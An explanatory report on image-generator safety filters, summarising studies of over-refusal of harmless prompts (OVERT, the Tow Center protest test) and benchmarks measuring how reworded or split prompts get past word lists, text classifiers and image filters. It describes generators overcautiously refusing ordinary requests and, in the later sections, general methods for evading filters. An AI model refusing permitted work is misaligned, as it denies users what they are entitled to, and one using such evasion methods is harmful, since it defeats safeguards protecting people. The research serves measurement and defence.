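Google's services for developers have special rules for celebrities. Google Cloud lists a filter for photorealistic pictures of celebrities or children that violate its policies. For Google's video model Veo, it describes a filter that rejects photorealistic depictions of prominent people and mentions an allowlist of approved projects. A celebrity's consent may not be enough to get past such a filter. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports being blocked despite a signed licence from the artist.

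According to a Google help page, an adult who finds an AI-generated picture of themselves can upload it, verify their identity with a selfie and ask for a review. Google may then restrict the account of the user who made the picture. People can't use this process to have the picture taken down, and the page offers no way to opt out in advance.

Midjourney, an independent image service, had fewer rules. In mid-2024 its guidelines explicitly banned defamation but not deception or privacy violations. ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' terms, quotes a later or separate Midjourney rule against making images for political campaigns. The rule restricts a picture's purpose, so it would cover a candidate's own portrait in a campaign leaflet but not necessarily a fake photograph made for fun.

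### Early evidence that rules and behaviour diverge

Written rules do not reliably predict what a generator will draw. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) compared the published guidelines of Stability AI, OpenAI, Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe with the behaviour of five models. The researchers sent each model 161 prompts, most of them requests for realistic portraits of types of people who may face stigma. The services blocked or limited 24.17% of the 805 attempts.

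The models blocked many subjects that no published rule banned. Four of the five refused to show a breastfeeding baby, and Stable Diffusion 3 classified pictures of a person with severe acne as unsafe. All five blocked every prompt containing the word "nude", even one about museum visitors looking at a sculpture, although only OpenAI and Midjourney specifically banned non-explicit nudity.

The researchers also found that every model drew a mafia boss and an assassin, although most of the companies banned illegal activity and all of them banned violence. This is weaker evidence of a broken rule, because a portrait of a criminal doesn't have to show a crime, and mafia bosses are common characters in films.

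The prompts about politics named no real politicians, but the results show how hard it can be to link a refusal to a policy. Only DALL·E 3 restricted any of the 13 prompts. It refused to draw a fascist president, returned a black screen for an environmentalist one, and produced fewer than the usual four pictures for a liberal or a conservative. The only subject it drew without restriction was a communist dictator. Riccio and colleagues consider this consistent with OpenAI's guidelines, the only ones of the five to list politics as a restricted subject. But they used DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, and Microsoft's guidelines did not list politics, so a user who had read them would not have expected the refusals.

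Riccio and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some blocks could be due to chance, especially the missing pictures. Three of the five models came from Stability AI and none from Adobe, so the study can compare rules with behaviour for at most three companies.

### Fifteen public figures at a protest

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested real names in 2025. It asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at the scene of a protest. Columbia Journalism Review published the results on October 9 and describes five of the generators:

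- Grok showed all fifteen.
- Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift.
- ChatGPT showed about half, including J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York.
- Gemini had been among the most restrictive, but after an update that month it made realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo.
- Sora showed people only if they had created a cameo, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had.

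Sora's behaviour matched its written rule, but ChatGPT's did not clearly do so. Under the March 2025 policy, ChatGPT should have drawn any adult public figure in a harmless scene unless that person had opted out. It may have refused because several of the fifteen had opted out, because the chat model tended to avoid protest scenes, or because a filter blocked requests in error. The Tow Center tested only one type of scene, so its results can't separate these explanations. Requesting images of the same people at a birthday party would help, because an opt-out should block both scenes.

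By October 2025, Gemini was making realistic pictures of identifiable people, which Google had barred in August 2024. Google had last modified its Prohibited Use Policy in December 2024, so a user who followed only that document would have missed the change.

Fifteen names are enough to show large differences between services, but not to rank Grok and Meta AI, which differed by one person. If ChatGPT refused seven people whom Grok drew, and Grok refused none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance only about 1.6% of the time. Even if the fifteen had been a random sample of public figures, Grok's true refusal rate could have been as high as 18%, and ChatGPT's anywhere from about 21% to 73%, assuming ChatGPT refused seven.

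The names were not a random sample, and the published account has no table of results by person and no repeat runs. It therefore can't show whether a service protects one party more than another, or whether Meta AI had a firm rule about Swift. It also measures only whether a service agreed to draw someone, not how closely the picture resembled them. Grok and Meta AI both tried to draw Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor, but the pictures didn't look like him. A protest is also a fairly neutral scene, so the results don't show how the services would handle requests for a fake arrest, or for the sexualised edits that caused a scandal at Grok a few months later.

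Columbia Journalism Review describes the results as part of a wider retreat from safeguards, which politicians have made easier by using AI-generated video themselves. Cuomo's campaign had just released an advertisement showing an AI-generated Cuomo driving a subway train. Anika Collier Navaroli, a fellow at the Tow Center, warned that such videos normalise something that will be harmful when malicious people use it. The article also describes AI videos that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted to parody Trump's social media posts. But a return to the 2024 rules would block that kind of political satire too.

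Independent tests of this kind may become riskier to run. Riccio and colleagues found Midjourney hard to study because it could ban users who repeatedly sent flagged prompts. OpenAI's current usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", and users who break them can lose access. OpenAI doesn't define the term there, so researchers can't be sure whether requesting images of fifteen public figures at a protest would count.

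## OVERT: a benchmark of harmless requests that are refused

OVERT, the 2025 benchmark of harmless prompts, covers a wider range of requests than tests with politicians and other public figures. It includes nine kinds of content, among them privacy, copyright, self-harm and violence. Cheng and colleagues wrote harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired them with harmful versions, and sent both sets to four image models. They tested DALL-E 3 both in ChatGPT, which refused 51.7% of the harmless prompts, and through OpenAI's API, which refused 18.5%.

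### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

The researchers began with WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for text chatbots, and kept the harmless ones that an overcautious chatbot might refuse, such as a question asking for James Bond's driving licence number. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, rewrote these as image requests, such as one for a picture of Bond's official driving record. For violence and discrimination, the original questions were too mild or silly to cause refusals, so Gemini wrote new prompts from instructions and examples. One asks for a scene from a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger.

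Gemini then labelled every prompt harmless or harmful, and the researchers discarded the harmful ones. Because the same model had written the prompts, two of the researchers checked 100 labels per category by hand. Gemini had labelled 764 of these 900 prompts harmless, and the researchers agreed with 746 of those labels (98%).

Many of the remaining prompts were too innocent to be a useful test. To find the more provocative ones, the researchers gave each prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta, and counted its refusals. In five categories, including privacy and sexual content, one refusal was enough to keep a prompt. Prompts about violence needed two, discrimination five, unethical or unsafe actions six, and illegal activities all eight.

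This left 4,600 harmless prompts. The tests used a shorter version with 200 per category, or 1,800 in all. Gemini also rewrote these as harmful requests, of which 1,785 remained after filtering. The harmful version of the *Macbeth* prompt is a request for a photograph of a crime scene with a body.

### Why these are not everyday refusal rates

Gemini was told to write prompts likely to set off a filter, and Chameleon then removed many that didn't. The refusal rates, including ChatGPT's 51.7%, are therefore for requests close to the boundary of what a cautious model accepts, and don't measure how often the models refuse what people usually ask for.

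The selection also affects comparisons between categories. A prompt that Chameleon refuses half the time has a 99.6% chance of being refused at least once in eight tries, but only a 0.4% chance of being refused all eight times. The prompts about illegal activities are therefore much more likely to be refused than those about privacy, at least by Chameleon, so a service could refuse more of them without having a stricter rule about crime.

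Some harmful prompts probably also ended up in the benchmark. In the hand check, the researchers judged 4 of the 71 prompts about illegal activities that Gemini had classified as harmless to be harmful. If Chameleon always refused those 4 and consistently refused a quarter of the other 67, the harmful share would rise from 6% of the prompts checked to 19% of those it consistently refused. Even then, harmful prompts would explain only part of the refusals, since ChatGPT and FLUX1.1 Pro each refused over 70% of the prompts in this category.

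In the launch tests of GPT-4o image generation, the rate of wrongful refusals depended heavily on the choice of prompts. OpenAI's full system wrongly refused 14.4% of permitted requests in the testers' adversarial conversations but only 0.7% of those based on real-world use. If the 0.7% refusal rate had stayed the same and each request asked for one image, the recent volume of 4 billion images a week would mean about 28 million wrongly refused requests a week.

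### Refusals by category and service

Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmful ones.

| Category | DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | DALL-E 3 API | Imagen 3 | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 88.0 / 93.0 | 7.5 / 55.0 | 36.0 / 58.5 | 14.5 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Information about organisations | 91.0 / 94.0 | 22.0 / 76.8 | 17.5 / 33.3 | 3.0 / 5.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
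| Copyright | 47.0 / 72.0 | 5.5 / 34.5 | 9.5 / 14.5 | 3.0 / 11.5 | 0.5 / 0.0 |
| Discrimination | 28.0 / 60.0 | 11.0 / 16.0 | 13.0 / 23.2 | 34.5 / 58.8 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| Self-harm | 10.0 / 57.0 | 9.0 / 74.2 | 18.0 / 54.0 | 35.0 / 92.4 | 4.0 / 6.1 |
| Sexual content | 36.5 / 100.0 | 34.0 / 98.5 | 68.0 / 100.0 | 62.0 / 99.5 | 7.5 / 16.5 |
| Illegal activities | 74.0 / 67.0 | 42.5 / 48.7 | 48.0 / 58.9 | 72.5 / 58.4 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
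| Unethical or unsafe actions | 57.0 / 75.0 | 20.0 / 57.8 | 19.5 / 34.7 | 12.5 / 58.3 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| Violence | 34.0 / 69.0 | 15.0 / 53.5 | 32.5 / 60.0 | 86.5 / 97.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| **Average** | 51.7 / 76.3 | 18.5 / 57.2 | 29.1 / 48.6 | 35.9 / 54.6 | 2.0 / 3.0 |
| **Gap between the averages** | 24.6 | 38.7 | 19.5 | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Most category rates have a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. For ChatGPT, the margin is up to 10 points because the researchers tested it by hand on only 100 prompts per category.

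The last row, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, measures how well a service tells the two apart. A service that refused everything would have a gap of zero, as would one that refused nothing. ChatGPT refused more harmful prompts than any other service, but the API had the largest gap because it refused far fewer harmless ones.

These gaps probably understate how well the services distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers selected the harmless prompts for their tendency to cause refusals but didn't select the harmful ones this way. Comparing the services' gaps is still fair, because all the services got prompts from the same two sets.

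Every service's refusal rate varied with the type of content. ChatGPT refused 88% of the harmless prompts about individuals' privacy and 10% of those about self-harm. Chameleon's selection rule was the same for both categories, so different thresholds can't explain the difference. FLUX, by contrast, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence and 3% of those about copyright.

### ChatGPT and the programming interface

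ChatGPT's refusal rate was 33.2 percentage points higher than the API's for prompts that OVERT classes as harmless, and 19.1 points higher for harmful ones. The API already refused most of the harmful prompts, which left less room for an increase, but the odds of refusal also rose more for harmless prompts. The odds were 5.9 times as high for a harmful prompt as for a harmless one through the API, and 3.0 times as high in ChatGPT.

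Privacy accounts for much of the difference. ChatGPT refused around nine in ten harmful and harmless prompts alike in both privacy categories. Without those two categories, ChatGPT's gap would be 30.5 points and the API's 35.2. ChatGPT was also more lenient about self-harm, refusing 57% of the harmful prompts compared with the API's 74.2%.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that both products used the same filters and that OpenAI set them more strictly in ChatGPT because it has a broader audience. Another likely cause is the chat model that first receives a ChatGPT request, since its refusals also added to over-refusal in GPT-4o image generation.

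Some of the refusals may not have been for safety reasons. One harmless prompt, for example, asks for a picture of Buckingham Palace's opening hours. If ChatGPT replied that it couldn't check the current hours, the keyword search could have counted that as a refusal.

The researchers also told DALL-E 3 not to rewrite the prompts. Rewriting could have made some prompts sound less alarming before a filter checked them, so ordinary users may have had fewer refusals than OVERT suggests.

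The complaints about gpt-image-2 in the *API Issue* thread suggest the opposite. One developer reports asking for an aerobics show with two presenters in goth make-up. The API blocked the finished pictures as sexual, even on the less restrictive setting, but ChatGPT drew the scene from the same text. Another developer had trouble getting a picture of two women whispering secrets. These are anecdotes, with no counts of successful requests, and ChatGPT may have reworded the text before drawing.

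### How the filters shape the pattern

FLUX relied on an output filter for sexual, violent and similar images, set to its strictest level. This explains why its refusal rates were high for violence and low for privacy and copyright. The filter checks only the picture, and a bloody dagger looks much the same in a theatre as at a crime scene, so it will often block both. A picture of someone's private records may look like any other document, so the filter lets it through.

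The DALL-E 3 API also had a language model that checked the prompt. A language model can detect from the wording that a record belongs to a fictional spy, which helps to explain why the API refused 55% of the harmful prompts about individuals' privacy but only 7.5% of the harmless ones. Google's Imagen 3 also filtered both prompts and pictures, but it was much stricter about harmless prompts on sexual topics, such as sex education, and refused 68% of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Google and OpenAI had different policies.

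Stable Diffusion 3.5's safety checker looks mainly for sexual content, yet it blocked just 16.5% of the harmful sexual prompts.

ChatGPT and FLUX both refused more of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones. In one pair, a harmless prompt for a video game in which the player plans heroin smuggling was refused, while a harmful prompt for smugglers in a warehouse marking routes on a map was accepted. Cheng and colleagues consider this a sign that the refusal mechanisms may have critical flaws.

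ChatGPT's difference is only 7 points on about 100 prompts of each kind, which could easily be chance. FLUX's difference of 14 points is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. But it could be partly due to how the prompts were selected, which was strictest in this category. Chameleon had refused each of the harmless prompts eight times out of eight, while the harmful prompts were not selected this way.

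FLUX's output filter is another possible explanation. It could pass an image of people standing around a map but block a game scene full of drugs or weapons, because only the second looks criminal. The model judges also had trouble when they couldn't see the prompts. They rated 85.3% of FLUX's responses to the harmful prompts in this category as safe without the prompts, compared with 71.1% when they could read them. Both figures count refusals as safe.

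### The trade-off between safety and over-refusal

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between the refusal rate for harmless prompts and the safe response rate for harmful ones, which counts both refusals and harmless pictures. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in exactly the same order. They describe the result as a fundamental trade-off between over-refusal and safety.

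The researchers' chart has 20 points, one for each service in each of four broad groups of content. The published rates give a correlation of about 0.91 for those points but only 0.70 for the five service averages, so the averages alone can't produce the value of 0.898. A correlation of at least 0.70 would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

The 20 points mix differences between services with differences between categories. A single service that is strict about privacy and lax about copyright will produce a correlation, even if no company has had to accept more over-refusal to become safer. The API also refused fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones than both Imagen 3 and FLUX, so in principle those two services could have improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

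A company does face a trade-off when it adds another safeguard to the same system, as the chat model's refusals in GPT-4o image generation showed. For prompts based on real-world use, OpenAI found that these refusals reduced rule-breaking from 7.1% to 6.8% and raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 0.7%, a much smaller increase than in the adversarial conversations.

Sometimes a company knowingly accepts that it will refuse some harmless requests. At the same launch, OpenAI barred users from editing realistic photographs of children and built a classifier to detect them, designed to treat doubtful cases as children. In the test, the classifier correctly identified 97% of the photorealistic children but only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults, so some young-looking adults would have been unable to edit pictures of themselves.

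### Rewording harmless requests

To test whether safer-sounding wording would reduce refusals of harmless requests, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the prompts in two categories. Refusals fell, but people who compared the two versions found that only 66.2% of the rewritten prompts about sexual topics and 44.0% of those about illegal activities kept their original meaning. Gemini had often replaced sensitive words with vaguer ones, which changed the subject of the picture.

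A user benefits only if the service accepts the new prompt and the prompt still describes the right picture. If a service accepts a share $a$ of the rewritten prompts and a share $f$ keep their meaning, the share that do both must lie within these limits:

$$\max(0,\ a+f-1)\ \le\ \text{useful share}\ \le\ \min(a,f)$$

| Category and service | Accepted before rewriting | Accepted after rewriting | Accepted with the meaning intact |
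|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, ChatGPT | 63.5% | 93.0% | 59–66% |
| Sexual content, Imagen 3 | 32.0% | 49.5% | 16–50% |
| Sexual content, FLUX1.1 Pro | 38.0% | 58.1% | 24–58% |
| Illegal activities, ChatGPT | 26.0% | 97.0% | 41–44% |
| Illegal activities, Imagen 3 | 52.0% | 98.0% | 42–44% |
| Illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro | 27.5% | 54.0% | 0–44% |

Rewriting prompts about illegal activities helped ChatGPT users, but much less than the acceptance rate suggests. Imagen 3 users would have been worse off, because it accepted 52% of the original prompts in that category and at most 44% of the rewritten ones kept the original meaning. This assumes the researchers judged meaning on the same prompts they sent to the services. A company that rewrites prompts automatically could achieve a low refusal rate while giving many users images they didn't ask for.

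### Who decides what is harmless

Gemini and two of the researchers classified prompts as harmless using the researchers' definitions. Those definitions allow crime in a video game, which a company with many young users might prohibit. Cheng and colleagues show how to generate new prompts for stricter policies. One such policy prohibits crime in video games, and another prohibits blood and broken bodies in depictions of violence. But they didn't test the services against each company's own rules, so some of the refusals they counted as excessive may follow company policy.

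Whether some of the "harmful" prompts are harmful is debatable too. One describes smugglers studying a map, which would be an ordinary scene in a crime film. The model judges' verdicts also depended heavily on whether they could see the prompts. They considered 19.5% of Stable Diffusion's responses to harmful prompts safe when they could see the prompts, and 70.7% when they couldn't. For prompts about discrimination, the figure rose from 19.1% to 95.4%. The comparison doesn't show which verdicts were more accurate.

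Members of the public don't always agree with specialists either. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that people's safety ratings of AI-generated images differed by age, gender and ethnicity. Diverse groups of raters objected to images that reflected social biases but that experts had considered safe. Raters and experts disagreed less about sexual and violent images, although the experts rejected some violent ones that the other raters accepted. OVERT's labels are therefore probably more reliable for sexual content than for discrimination, for which a panel of two researchers is particularly small.

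Researchers can also measure safety from several points of view. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked models to score pictures from 0 to 4 as a particular group, such as Asian women of Generation X, would perceive them. This shows disagreement, but a company must still choose whose rating to use when deciding whether to give the user the picture.

### Measurements from 2026

No 2026 study directly repeats OVERT, but several measure parts of the same problem with newer models. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators with 669 requests for images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records, fake app screens and diagrams of dangerous acts. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, and Alibaba's Wan 2.7 Image the least, at 0.45%.

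These rates don't prove that generators have become laxer since OVERT, because the requests are so different. A forged record contains no blood or nudity, so filters designed for those will miss it. GPT Image 2 also made some of the most convincing harmful pictures. Three model judges scored 94.62% of its results above 4 out of 5 for how fully they realised the harmful purpose. That matches 633 of the 669 requests, which is every request the model didn't refuse.

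Google's Nano Banana 2 refused only 2.99% of these harmful requests for forged records, but it returned no picture for about a fifth of the neutral prompts tested by Dai and colleagues, which included ordinary scenes such as someone sprinting on a track. The comparison is rough because Dai and colleagues count every missing picture, while Zhu and colleagues exclude technical failures.

How often models refuse also depends on the type of intellectual property. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (March 2026) sent 14 models 1,809 prompts about celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. All 11 commercial services refused some prompts, but they refused logos least often. The researchers work for Sony, which owns many films and games. They don't claim that every recognisable picture breaks the law, so some of the refusals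 they counted may have been unnecessary.

Unlike the March 2025 system card, OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no over-refusal rate, but they contain some evidence on the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. On prompts designed to produce hateful pictures, OpenAI blocked 16.9% with Images 2.0 and 11.9% with the main 2.5 model, while the share of unsafe pictures shown stayed at 0.36%. The newer system returned more safe pictures, which may mean less unnecessary blocking or simply more softened pictures.

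Better filters could reduce the trade-off further. Zhu and colleagues tested several filters on 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of the same types. Five existing safety filters caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, caught 62.6% when given a general safety instruction and 90.8% when made to check separately for relevant content, real harm and visual support for that harm. It wrongly flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures with either method, so its true error rate on such pictures is probably below 1.5%. The test didn't focus on harmless pictures that look dangerous, which OVERT would add.

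Such mistakes still happen with current models. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, describes GPT Image 2 refusing to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. This is one refusal in one creative project, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses requests for fiction.

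## Tests of whether blocked content can be obtained by rewording

When Cheng and colleagues had harmless prompts reworded, the services accepted more of them, but many of the new prompts no longer meant the same thing. Other researchers reword harmful prompts to measure how often a service returns content that it refuses when asked directly. Motoki and colleagues did this on a small scale by reframing three refused political requests. Larger tests show that the results depend heavily on what a filter examines. A filter detects harm only through certain words, meanings or kinds of picture, so a request can avoid those and still lead to the forbidden image.

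### The benchmark T2I-RiskyPrompt

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, collected 6,432 prompts for pictures that companies commonly restrict. They based their categories on the policies of seven services and companies, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Google and Meta. The six categories have 14 subcategories:

- pornography: explicit and borderline;
- violence: weapons and conflicts, and blood;
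- disturbing content: terrifying pictures, and others such as decay or infestation;
- illegal activities: drugs, illegal trade, theft and robbery, and other crimes;
- copyright: logos and cartoon characters;
- political sensitivity: political figures and political metaphors.

Some of these definitions are broader than most companies' rules. "Political figures" covers any picture of a political leader, so an official portrait of a president counts as risky, and "blood" includes medical images. A high score on the benchmark therefore doesn't mean a model mostly drew things a company would ban.

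The researchers started with 12,251 prompts, some from older datasets and some written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o reworded most of them to be clearer, and people checked the prompts' categories. The researchers then ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded those that didn't produce the intended content. For the rest, they recorded which visible elements made the images risky.

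A small model uses those notes to judge new images. It receives the image and the list of risky elements for that prompt, and checks whether the image contains any of them. With these lists, the model recognised 91.8% of risky images, compared with 71.0% with only the general definition of the category. For illegal trade, its success rate rose from 2.4% to 86.0%, probably because a general definition doesn't describe what an illegal sale looks like.

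Zhang and colleagues generate two images per prompt and count the prompt as successful if the judge flags either as risky, but they don't report how often the judge wrongly flags harmless images. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images, independently, almost 10% of prompts with two harmless images would count as successes.

### How the filters compared

The researchers added several filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a downloadable model from 2022. Two filters checked the prompt: a word list and a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text by its meaning. Two checked the finished picture: a classifier for sexual content and Q16, which mainly recognises other offensive content, such as violence. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced at least one risky image. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the researchers sent 700 prompts both in plain form and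 disguised with five published methods.

| Filter | All prompts, plain | 700 prompts, plain | 700 prompts, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Word list | 11.9% | 2% | 10–64% |
| Text classifier | 24.7% | 19% | 23–52% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% | 67% | 71–79% |
| Q16 image classifier | 51.0% | 47% | 53–58% |
| All four together | 8.9% | 0% | 3–25% |

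The paper gives an average of 17.0% for the text classifier on all prompts, but its results for the 14 subcategories average 24.7%.

On plain prompts, the word list was the best single filter. However, the researchers built it from the benchmark's own prompts, using the most frequent risky words in most subcategories and every name of a politician, brand or cartoon character. It would probably catch fewer prompts written by someone else. It also contains everyday words such as "cash", "ants" and "kissing", so it would block many harmless prompts. The researchers didn't test the filters on harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have got a perfect score.

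Disguising the prompts weakened the word list most, raising the share of risky images from 2% to between 10% and 64%, depending on the method. The method that reached 64% against the word list reached only 23% against the text classifier, so a method's success against one filter is a poor predictor of its success against another. Using all four filters together worked best, although one method still succeeded with a quarter of the prompts.

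The two image filters' main problem was that they missed most of the content even when the prompt was plain. Disguising the prompt raised the bypass rate by 4 to 12 percentage points against these filters and by 8 to 62 points against the word list. Zhang and colleagues conclude that image filters are more susceptible to bypasses, because disguised prompts got past them most often, but most of those pictures also got through with plain prompts.

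The 2% starting point is also uncertain. The researchers say they chose the 700 prompts at random, 50 per subcategory, yet the word list let through 11.9% of the full set, a gap too large to be chance. They may have changed the list between the tests or chosen prompts that it had already blocked. Several category headings in the published table of bypass results also appear to be in the wrong places, because the plain-prompt figures match the earlier filter comparison only if those headings are swapped. The averages are therefore more reliable than the figures for single categories.

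### Results on newer models

The bypass test covers only the 2022 model and no commercial service. For seven other downloadable models, Zhang and colleagues report what happened with plain prompts and no filters:

| Model | Prompts that produced a risky image |
|---|---|
| PixArt-alpha | 77.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 82.0% |
| CogView4 | 88.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 88.8% |
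| FLUX | 88.9% |
| HiDream | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3% |

None of the requests were refused, so these figures are not bypass success rates. The researchers conclude that more capable models carry greater risk because they follow instructions better. The benchmark kept only prompts that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX could draw, which gave those models an advantage. But CogView4, Janus-Pro and HiDream, which were not used to select prompts, also scored higher than the three older models.

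Some developers had made their models less able to draw sexual content, but the researchers found no similar suppression in the other categories. PixArt-alpha produced explicit pictures for 20.8% of sexual prompts, compared with 97.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. It drew weapons and conflicts for 92.8% of the prompts in that category.

Zhu and colleagues' test of forged records and other pictures with harmful uses suggests that capability matters for commercial generators too. Google's Gemini Nano Banana refused 2.69% of the requests and Nano Banana Pro refused 2.54%. AI judges scored 24.81% of Nano Banana's pictures above 4 out of 5 for how fully they realised the harmful purpose, compared with 85.56% of Nano Banana Pro's. A bypass that once produced a useless picture can therefore become more serious when the company improves the model, even if the filters stay the same.

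### Why rewording works

A list of banned words fails because an image model responds to the overall meaning of a description, so it may draw a forbidden subject that the prompt never names. A company can replace the list with a language model that judges what the finished picture would show. This would catch more disguised requests, but the language model has to infer the meaning and may mistake a history lesson or a film scene for a threat.

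A check can also fail if it examines each message separately, because a user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. The same problem arises when one filter examines an uploaded photograph and another examines the instruction for editing it. The defence is to check the whole exchange together. OpenAI lists combined analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts among its safeguards for Images 2.5, but the corresponding summary in the *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card does not mention it. However, a filter with more context can also block a harmless request because of earlier messages. For example, someone who has spent an hour planning a murder mystery might be refused a picture of an ordinary kitchen.

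Output filters don't depend on the prompt's wording, but many detect only a few kinds of harm. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the classifier for sexual content cut explicit pictures from 97.6% to 17.2%. It barely affected weapons and conflicts, which fell from 84.6% to 81.6%, or political figures, which fell from 91.4% to 91.2%. A company can add categories or use a general model that is given a written policy, but every new category brings its own mistakes. A filter for blood will block some surgical illustrations, and one for drugs may block a poster for a rehabilitation clinic. The judge in T2I-RiskyPrompt avoids some of the vagueness of these categories because people have already listed what to look for in each picture, but a live service has no such list for a new request.

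Harmful content can also appear as writing inside a picture. OpenAI named reliable text in images as a new capability when it launched GPT-4o image generation. A filter trained on bodies and weapons may miss a paragraph of dangerous instructions on a drawn blackboard. For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested this risk by having the model write answers to biology and cybersecurity questions inside images, then grading the answers. The models stayed below the company's "High" risk thresholds in both fields, but OpenAI still applies a biological safety policy to all inputs and outputs.

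A monitor that reads the text in pictures may wrongly block teaching diagrams and warning signs. OpenAI says that its image monitor for biology has precision and recall comparable to those of its text systems, but gives no numbers. (Precision is the share of blocked items that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the monitor blocks.) A study of text models, *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), shows how such a check can go wrong. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 answers from one model that a human reader considered harmless. In 32 of them, the model had refused the request, which was usually about bombs or weapons. The tool saw only the answer and may have reacted to the mention of the weapon.

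Finally, a user may not need to reword a request if another service accepts it as written. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark of models that handle both text and images, found no working safety filter in any of the open models it tested, while the leading commercial models did refuse. GPT-5 produced harmful content less often than Gemini 2.5 in every task, and most of GPT-5's harmless results were refusals. If a company responds by tightening its own filters, its users get more refusals, but people looking for the blocked content can still use another service.

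The developer of a downloadable model can try to remove certain content before release. Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods that suppress content during generation or by changing the model. They found that stronger protection generally made the pictures worse, which also affects people with harmless requests. No method worked well against copyrighted characters without this loss of quality, partly because the characters look so different from one another.

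### Why success rates cannot be compared between papers

*PC²* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026), a study by KAIST and other Korean institutions, found that political requests blocked by GPT-based generators succeeded in up to 86% of cases once disguised. The resulting pictures included real leaders with extremist symbols. The researchers told OpenAI and Google about their findings. Zhang and colleagues measured a lower rate, 64%, against a word list, but the two studies used different prompts, models, judges and rules for counting, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than a word list.

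*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when success rates can be compared. The paper covers text models, but its argument applies equally to images. A success rate estimates a probability, and two estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of event and both measure it accurately.

A bypass method's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method could choose the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second had a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

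The researchers then sent 160 undisguised prompts to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times each. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged successful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 bypass methods had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that method's apparent success could have come from repeated attempts.

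In image studies, the rate of unsafe output also depends on whether it is counted per image or per prompt. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines both rates for the same set of images. If every prompt produces one unsafe image out of five, the rate is 20% per image and 100% per prompt. T2I-RiskyPrompt reports the rate per prompt, with two images per prompt.

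Results depend just as much on the choice of prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the same eight models on six sets of prompts about sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content, using the same automatic detectors. On average, 32.0% of the pictures were risky with one older set and 74.1% with their own, which described the risky content more clearly.

Some prompts labelled "harmful" are not forbidden, so answering them is not a successful bypass. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how adult performers manage their online presence among the 160 prompts mentioned above. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

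Measured success rates also depend on how the responses are judged. Wan and colleagues had eight automatic judges assess 1,040 responses from two older text models. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human reader counted 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. One gave rates of 4.4% for the first model and 1.9% for the second, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Changing the score needed to count a response as harmful lowered one judge's rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point.

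Using the same judge for every system doesn't fully solve this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50%. A judge that is 80% accurate on each could still produce measured rates of 46% and 60%. This happens if it detects 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses on the first system, but detects 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

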